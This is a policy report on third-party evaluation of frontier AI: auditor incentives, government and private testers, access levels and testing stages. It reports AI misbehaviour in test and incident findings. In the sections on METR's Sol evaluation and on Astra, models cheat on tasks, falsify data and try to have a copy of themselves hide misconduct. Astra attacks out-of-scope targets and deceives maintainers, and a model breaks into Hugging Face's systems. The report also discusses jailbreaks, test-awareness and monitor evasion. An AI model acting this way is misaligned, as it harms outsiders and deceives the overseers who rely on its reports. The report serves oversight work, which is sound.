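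Researchers asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much labour each kind of test would take if the risks proved high. For each of the four most demanding kinds, the estimate was 10 to 100 people working for a month per model, or 40 to 400 person-months for all four. A government that tested twelve models a year would need 40 to 400 full-time staff, plus managers and people to check the private auditors. These estimates date from early 2024 and are very rough, but they suggest that a team of a dozen would be too small.

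The study's larger limit is that it describes who audits whom but doesn't measure how well the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works when the evaluator suits the industry's conditions. But governments may have got their roles because of an old scandal or a political bargain, and some of the nine regimes may work badly.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether an auditor's incentives matter comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year.

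The existing rules looked fairly strict. The state certified the auditors, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

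The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. Half stayed under the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, they paid the auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate 35,000.

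Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in about 29 per cent of readings. For soot and other particles, they reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the re-checks found 59 per cent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, which shows that they already knew how to measure pollution accurately.

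Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the drop as 28 per cent. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide.

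The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one achieved. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not test it separately.

For AI, the trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the results, even when the auditors are competent and licensed. It is weaker evidence that the same remedy would work. A second team in Gujarat could test the same chimney a few days later and expect a similar reading, but a second team testing Heron might, without either team cheating, get a much higher score because it was better at elicitation.

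The reports in Gujarat also had consequences. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10 per cent of the plants. More honest tests of Heron might change nothing if nobody could act on the results. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, says the reform succeeded partly because Gujarat had an unusual history of court-monitored regulation and because industry and auditors already agreed that the old system was broken.

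### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have gone further than Gujarat's and let manufacturers' employees do much of the certifying. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some Boeing engineers to approve designs on its behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made that software much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. Boeing had also not classed a failure of the software as catastrophic, so the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not prohibit the design.

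A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the crashes and reported in 2020. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised engineers who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say over which individual engineers could act on the agency's behalf.

Stein and colleagues rank aviation second of their nine regimes for government involvement and use it as one of their models for the most critical AI tests. The crashes show a risk in that model. The FAA kept the legal power to judge the aircraft, but Boeing's staff collected most of the evidence and knew about the late change. A government that relied on Heron's developer for test results would run the same risk if the developer gave Heron new tools after the tests without reporting the change.

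Airliners became extremely safe over decades in which manufacturers' engineers did much of the checking, so the 737 MAX case does not prove that delegation is always a mistake. Nobody can know how the programme would have gone with more FAA staff. Delegation may be harder to do safely in AI, however, because regulators don't have the century of experience that helps their aviation counterparts recognise a normal result.

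### Ratings that the seller pays for

A credit rating is a private firm's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the company or bank selling the debt has usually paid for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their highest grade to large numbers of mortgage-backed securities. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

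Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the payments contributed to the agencies' errors, though the agencies may also have been wrong about house prices, as many people were. In one study, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by sellers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the seller-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, so both are weaker evidence than the trial in Gujarat.

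AI evaluators, like credit rating agencies, have few big customers, so losing one can take away a large share of their income. A Gujarat audit team with 15 plants might lose 7 per cent of its income if one plant left, while an AI evaluator with six equally important clients would lose 17 per cent. But investors bought mortgage securities because of their ratings, and few people buy access to an AI model because an evaluator has approved it. Evaluators can still do harm if ministers rely on their approval as investors relied on ratings.

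### Government testers

Governments could respond to these failures by doing the most dangerous tests themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of government institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Governments already employ people who know how nuclear and biological weapons work, and can give testers a legal right to enter a building. OpenAI stopped setting a firm threshold for nuclear risk partly because a private company cannot study it properly.

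Critics say that governments hire too slowly and pay too little to keep up. Stein and colleagues put the typical salary of a specialist AI engineer at $150,000 to $182,000 in 2024, well above equivalent salaries in most of the other industries they studied. But more than 70 per cent of the FDA's auditing staff are technical specialists, so agencies can recruit specialists when the public cares enough about the risk. A government could also keep a list of approved outside experts and call them in when several models need evaluating at once.

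Regulatory capture takes longer to develop. An official who hopes to work for Heron's developer next year, or who needs its goodwill to get access this year, has a reason to be lenient. A legal right of access removes the need for goodwill. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have tested weakens the incentive created by a possible job there, though it also makes the government job less attractive to good engineers.

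Political interference is harder to prevent. Ministers might want their country's AI industry to win, might already be using Heron in the armed forces, or might want to punish a developer whose chief executive has criticised them. Giving the head of the institute a fixed term and publishing the institute's methods and results would help. But a government cannot publish everything about a test for biological weapons, so outsiders would find it hardest to detect interference in the tests where government is most useful. The best protection may be for an allied country's institute to repeat some of those tests.

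People may also read too much into an official test. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying evaluations cannot yet "act as a 'certification' function". Heron's developer would still be tempted to advertise a good result as proof of safety. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, and Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address complaints about how it collected images of people's faces. An institute can reduce the problem by publishing what it tested and found without declaring that the model passed.

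### Licensed private auditors

Private firms can specialise and can grow faster than a government department. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market of commercial and nonprofit auditors who would see confidential information and examine whole companies, including their security and their internal use of models. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have some stake in the idea, but the paper also proposes a good deal of supervision. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could revoke accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer.

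One proposal sets out four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how far the auditor relied on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth, and nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level.

Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were already certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their licences. Six American AI companies plan to use a similar arrangement with fewer rules. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

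Defenders of licensing can answer that Gujarat rarely checked its auditors' work, and that regular re-checks would make a licence worth protecting. The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose a false clean report on Heron would bring an evaluator $200,000 in repeat business, while getting caught would cost it a licence worth $2 million. The expected penalty is:

chance of a re-check × chance that the re-check exposes the falsehood × value of the licence

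If a regulator re-checks one report in five and catches every false report it re-checks, the expected penalty for lying is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000, which makes lying unprofitable. But AI test results often differ for innocent reasons, so a different result on re-checking doesn't prove that a report was false. If re-checks expose only 40 per cent of false reports, the expected penalty falls to $160,000 and lying becomes profitable. To deter it, the regulator would have to re-check more than a quarter of reports. Licensing therefore suits checks with clear answers, such as who can copy Heron's weights, better than judgements about how much Heron would help a novice.

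### Auditors whom a public body appoints

A regulator could pick a private evaluator and pay it from a fund to which every developer contributes, so that the evaluator has no reason to please the developer it evaluates. This is the arrangement closest to the one that succeeded in Gujarat. Stein and colleagues note that it also gives a government access to a wider range of skills than it could employ directly.

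Having a regulator assign evaluators would be harder for AI than it was for auditing in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the trial and all could take the same measurements. There may be only a handful of groups that can test a frontier model for biological risk, and the regulator might assign a team skilled at hacking to a virology problem. Developers could also reasonably object to giving their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not choose, which might work for a rival the next month.

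A regulator could keep a separate list of evaluators for each kind of danger and draw at random from the relevant list. It could let a developer object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a contract with a competitor. If three groups can do the biology test and one is stricter, a random draw gives Heron a one-in-three chance of getting the strict group. If Heron could reject any one group without giving a reason, it could always avoid that group.

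Choosing the evaluator at random matters less than taking the choice away from the developer. Even if only one group in the country can do a particular test, the regulator can still set its fee, pay it regardless of what it finds and guarantee it several years of work. The regulator could also appoint the evaluator each January, so that the paperwork doesn't delay a launch later in the year.

This proposal has the best evidence of the three, and it should work well for security and governance checks, where there are enough competent firms. Government staff, working with appointed specialists, should probably lead the few tests that need classified knowledge or an unrestricted model. The developer can keep running its routine tests, as long as someone else repeats a random sample of them.

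These evaluators might not have looked for the bias that Gender Shades found, because it wasn't on their list of things to test. Independent researchers need some protection to look for unlisted problems, since a developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbours" for people who test models in good faith and follow accepted practice. A doctor who suspects that Heron gives dangerous advice about insulin could then ask it a few thousand questions and publish the answers without first getting the developer's permission.

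## Who evaluates frontier AI now, and with what access?

Developers run most of the tests on their own models. A few outside groups also test some of the leading models, usually shortly before release and on terms the developer has accepted. Two are government bodies, and the others are nonprofits and companies.

The UK AI Security Institute is a publicly funded part of a British government department and has depended on developers' cooperation to get unreleased models. Its American counterpart, also publicly funded, is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in May 2026, and "super intelligence" in its new name just means AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's agreements with developers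 as voluntary, so a company can refuse to hand over a model. CAISSI leads unclassified tests for what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

In May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that build on earlier, renegotiated ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of the government can take part.

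CAISSI doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISSI has since assessed it. Z.ai could not choose the tester or limit the tests, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model could also download it.

Among the private groups, METR, based in Berkeley, California, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It is a tax-exempt charity, according to Wikipedia's *METR*, so it has no shareholders. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by AI systems. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests for biological risks, and the security company Irregular tests hacking ability. None of these groups can compel a developer to do anything, and the auditors promised to the White House will also depend on a voluntary agreement.

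### What each kind of access can show

A developer can give a tester anything from an ordinary customer account to the company's own records. Each kind of access answers different questions:

| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | Whether a refusal hides real ability |
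| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the safeguards work |
| Signals showing which safeguard blocked a request | Where the protections are weakest | What the model would do wrong without being asked |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it noticed the test, cheated or considered deceiving someone | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
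| The weights | What happens inside the model, and what retraining can bring out | How the company uses the model |
| Internal documents and incident records | How the model behaves at work inside the company, and whether staff follow the rules | Anything that staff failed to notice or record |

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's full written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

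METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts:

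| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

A tester who saw only which tasks passed their automatic checks would have reported the last figure, about 24 times the first. METR trusted none of the three figures. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI ability and partly on OpenAI's own scores from other tests, which the company had shared.

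The incident reports gave METR evidence that no test before release could have provided. In some incidents, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since a company that catches obvious misbehaviour would probably catch worse. But METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour would take deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, and Astra misbehaved much less than Sol in most of the company's tests.

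A tester also needs enough time and a chance to test the version that customers will use. Adan and colleagues judge evaluations partly by AEF-1, a standard for independent testing. It calls for adequate technical access, computing power and time, and for freedom to choose the scope, the methods and how to present the results. When the UK institute tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute could not properly test the final safeguards itself.

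### Who tested GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's system card for Astra has results from five named organisations and four unnamed ones. It does not list METR or CAISSI, although CAISSI could have tested the model without the card mentioning it.

| Tester | What it tested | Version and time |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Conduct in simulated hacking exercises and safety research, and how far people can rely on the model's written reasoning | Version not given; "limited" time for the tests of reasoning |
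| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two |
| SecureBio | Biological ability and safeguards | A pre-release version, one without biological safeguards, and two with safeguards |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Neither given |
| Gray Swan | Whether instructions hidden in web pages or files can hijack the model | A version with safeguards; time not given |
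| Four private organisations | Ways round the safeguards | Special access showing which safeguard had blocked a request; time not given |

Astra never attacked the off-limits system in OpenAI's hacking exercises, but the UK institute's most important result was sharply different. The institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in simulations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). In some of these attacks, it slipped malicious code into public software projects and deceived their maintainers. All of this was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

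Both results can be accurate. OpenAI planted two services for Astra to attack, while the institute let it target almost anything online. OpenAI warned that a score of zero in its test did not show that Astra would respect every limit. Running OpenAI's test another thousand times might have given the same result each time, because the behaviour appeared in a different situation. This is a good reason to have an outsider design some of the tests as well as repeat the developer's.

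Clear instructions helped a great deal. When the institute explicitly prohibited using the internet, Astra broke the rule in only 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, a security company that ran 10,000 similar exercises a year with the same instruction could still expect about 40 violations.

How Astra would behave on the real internet is less clear. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised the simulation, the 12 per cent figure would be much less worrying. But the institute noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before breaking rules there. The institute was running further experiments to find out which explanation fits Astra.

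Apollo's results were more favourable, but Apollo did not put much weight on them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. A tester who could run the task only 100 times with Astra would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

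Astra often recognised that it was being tested, and about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting mentioned this. Given this awareness and the limited time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo also had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

OpenAI gives users summaries of Astra's reasoning, which could help outsiders supervise the model, but the institute also found that up to 80 per cent of them were missing in long simulated hacking runs. It had planned to rely on such summaries to monitor models during its own hacking tests. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could also solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.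 The institute did not test whether Astra gets past monitors, and it lacked time for the longer tests that would have made its findings more useful.

In biology, SecureBio saw progress in work that OpenAI's own tests barely covered. It asked models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers without help. The version of Astra without safeguards reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for Sol. The two models had scored almost the same on an OpenAI test that asked for predictions about engineered viruses.

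Outside evaluators sometimes found less than the company did. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The browser break-in happened in OpenAI's own trials, where Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. If the decision about the Critical level had rested on Irregular's tests alone, Astra might have been rated below it.

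The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a technique to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. This requirement seems sensible, since a model too confused to write working code is of little use to a criminal. But OpenAI chose both the testers and the criteria, and its card does not state how long the testers had.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that made Astra look worse, including the 12 per cent figure. A less confident company might have left that test out of its card.

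### When does a developer have to let reviewers in?

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. They apply to the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, which assess its models and safeguards together. Outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves so much out of its public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

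A report on a model just below the research threshold needs no review, even if Anthropic redacts half the pages. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees separate from the board) can each decide that the redactions are significant. The trust can also ask for a review at any other time, though that review may be private.

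The rules on who can do the review are stricter. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The trust has to approve the choice. Anthropic also wants reviewers with good reasons to be candid, which would rule out, for example, a team that depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. That example does not cover an evaluator that gets 90 per cent of its income from AI developers, though such an evaluator would find it very hard to offend them.

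Reviewers get the full report, except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the evidence is sufficient, the reasoning is sound and the redactions are fair. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

METR had less freedom under its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol before it was published. METR said there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on private information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on, but it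 supported the arrangement as a way to work out what good outside testing involves before anyone makes it compulsory.

The main weakness of Anthropic's rules is that they don't require a developer to delay a release until the review is finished. Suppose Heron's developer adopted them, and its executives approved a report and sent it to the board on 1 March. The reviewers would receive it by 8 March and have until 7 April to comment, but Heron could go on sale in the meantime. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before its board and trustees look at a report, and that it may later require this.

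Anthropic also promises to hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it has followed its own main procedures. This check could establish that a risk report came out on time and went to the right people, but it would not cover whether the report was accurate.

Other developers promise less outside scrutiny. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on an internal safeguards report, which Astra's system card summarizes. The company showed its biological attack scenarios to selected outsiders, but the card does not describe an outside review of the full report. The GovAI reviewer of Google DeepMind's latest framework also found too little outside accountability.

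Many companies' safety policies did not even include strong internal checks when researchers last compared them all. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. The grades cover only written policies from 2025.

### The White House and CAISSI

CAISI has come under closer political control in 2026. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes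 both details to the news site The Information, which cited government officials.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department and says the request had raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the story, adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

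The request could have an innocent reason, since several agencies know about hacking and weapons and the White House is well placed to coordinate them. Nothing in these reports shows that anyone changed a test result. But an informal line of command leaves few records, and outsiders cannot check the results of a centre that does not publish them. If a White House official asked the staff to go easy on a favoured company, the public would probably not find out.

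The centre's official duties can conflict. NIST says they include testing models for national security risks, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensuring American dominance of international standards. If the centre publicly found that a leading American model was dangerous, it would fulfil the first duty but also give foreign regulators an argument for the rules it is supposed to resist.

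### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI raised another question: how freely a developer's staff can talk to an outside evaluator. On 9 October 2026, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

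The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI has good reason to protect some information, and METR itself wrote in June that developers should be able to share technical details without those details spreading further. But much of what METR learned about Sol came from incidents that OpenAI told it about. If employees now think they could lose their jobs for talking to METR, it may stop hearing from the people who know where the problems are, even if it keeps its access to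 the models.

### Who lacks the means to test?

Many evaluators lack the computers, money or models to run a test on their own terms, so they never reach a dispute over access. Adan and colleagues studied this in Africa, where by one UN estimate only 5 per cent of people working in AI have adequate computing power. They searched academic databases, reports and public code for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, assessed 47 and kept the 12 that met all their criteria.

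For each project they asked who designed the tests and who controlled the computers, data, money and models. They counted a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasted. Free credits from an AI or cloud company counted only as partial control, because the company can withdraw them. The answers produce four situations. Three of them appeared among the African projects, while running a test that someone else had designed appeared only in joint tests by government institutes:

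| | Others control the resources | The evaluator controls at least some of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Others design the test** | The evaluator supplies data or tasks, as Kenya's AI Safety Institute did | The evaluator runs someone else's test, as the EU's AI Office did |
| **The evaluator designs the test** | The evaluator has a plan but cannot carry it out or keep it going alone, as with the African company Lelapa AI | The evaluator works fairly independently but on a small scale, as with AfroBench, a set of tests in African languages |

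Adan and colleagues then checked whether the pattern was limited to Africa by looking at the roles of all ten government institutes in three published joint tests. Most of the ten are from rich countries, but only the institutes that led each exercise ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but no further. Rich countries can evidently end up in supporting roles too, though they could more easily afford to move out of them.

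The study covers twelve projects, too few to represent a continent, and it could include only those with good records. Those records show who ran a test, but not who else could have. The study is therefore better evidence of how evaluators divide the work than of how much skill each country has.

The division matters because a model can be safe in one language and not in another. Suppose Heron refuses 98 of 100 requests to write a scam in English but only 80 in Kiswahili. A team in Nairobi could discover this with an ordinary customer account. If Heron's developer then announced a fix, the team would have to rerun its tests on the new version. If its free credits had run out, it would have to rely on the developer's claim that the fix works. Three years of guaranteed computing power would probably help such a team more than a larger grant of credits that expired in six months, provided the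 team could also choose its own tests and publish its findings.

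## At what stage should a model be evaluated?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new inventions. While a technology is young, people can change it fairly easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Before Heron's training starts, its developer can redesign it by editing a plan but has no model to test. A year after launch, the developer knows a great deal about Heron's faults, but hundreds of hospitals may already be using it.

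### How medicines deal with the dilemma

Drug companies test in stages and expose more people at each one. After testing a new drug on cells and animals, they typically give it to 20 to 100 people in a phase 1 trial, mostly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 up to about 3,000. Regulators then decide whether the company may sell the drug, and doctors continue to report problems once it is on sale.

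The reports from doctors matter because trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. If a million people take the drug, it will seriously harm about 100 of them. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after US regulators approved it, after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

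OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra to a small, monitored group first, which Fortune (2026) described, followed a similar pattern.

The parallel fails in several ways. Most importantly, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, whose main risk is to the consumer, but a powerful model can harm outsiders while its developer is only storing it or using it in-house. A small first group of users also gives less protection than a small drug trial, because a pill harms the patient who takes it, while one user of Heron could start an epidemic. The developer therefore has to choose its first users carefully as well as keep them few. Heron also gets new tools and more training after approval, whereas a drug stays the same chemical.

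### Five chances to test

A developer can test at each stage of a model's life, and what it gains in knowledge from waiting it tends to lose in control:

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still prevent | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which dangers to expect, from forecasts and risk models | All harm from the model, including theft | Experts' time and some small training runs | Abilities that nobody predicted |
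| Training | How ability and behaviour change as the model grows | Harm from the rest of the training run | Computing power, and pauses in the run | Abilities that appear only after refinement |
| Before internal deployment | What the nearly finished model can do and tends to do | Damage to the company's own systems and to later models | Delays to the company's research | Behaviour that appears only over months of real work |
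| Before release | Whether the safeguards work | Misuse by customers | Lost sales, and delayed benefits to users | Rare failures and new ways round the safeguards |
| After release | What people actually do with the model | Further harm, if the company still controls the model | Monitoring, and some of the users' privacy | Harm that happens out of the company's sight |

### Planning and training

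METR wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid building one their safeguards cannot handle. It points out that training is harder to reverse than use. If customers misuse Heron, the developer can switch off their access. But once the weights exist, thieves may steal them even if the developer never trains the model further.

Developers forecast a model's abilities by training smaller versions first. Suppose three small versions of Heron, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, solve 6, 12 and 24 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. From this pattern, the developer would forecast 48 per cent for the full model. If it considers 60 per cent dangerous, it may prepare no extra protection, and then find that the finished model solves 70 per cent.

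Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this kind of surprise among the limits of its own analysis, because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Forecasts are useful for deciding which testers to book and which safeguards to start building, but the risk of such surprises makes them a poor reason to skip a later test.

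During training, testers can examine a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. If a checkpoint does badly, the developer can change the rest of the training. But an unrefined checkpoint may score well below the finished model, so testers may have to spend time and computing power refining a copy of it to get useful results.

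A model can also do harm during training, when it practises tasks with real tools. OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now uses detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar sacrifice at Anthropic, which paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. The engineers had to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the monitor. If Heron loses marks whenever a monitor catches it cheating, it can raise its marks by cheating less or by hiding the cheating better, and nobody can tell from the marks which it did.

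### Before internal deployment

In January 2025 METR criticised safety policies that focused on testing models before release. Even before release, thieves could steal a model's weights, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals, perhaps by sabotaging research. METR agreed that pre-release tests are probably necessary, but wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It noted that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone has a product to sell.

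Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) added an economic argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research. AI researchers do a developer's scarcest and most valuable work, so a model that can replace them might be worth more inside the company than on sale. The leading developer could use its model to get further ahead, and might stop selling its best models. Stix and colleagues recommended that before using a model internally, developers test it for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They also proposed a system card at that stage, limits on which employees may use the model, and a board to supervise its use.

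The economic argument looks stronger now than it did then. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. A test done only before release would never apply to that model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Such a pause prevents misuse by new customers, but it doesn't by itself stop a company's engineers from using the models.

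Models have already caused harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still evaluating them, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know about it for a week. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI's public products had better safeguards than its own evaluations did.

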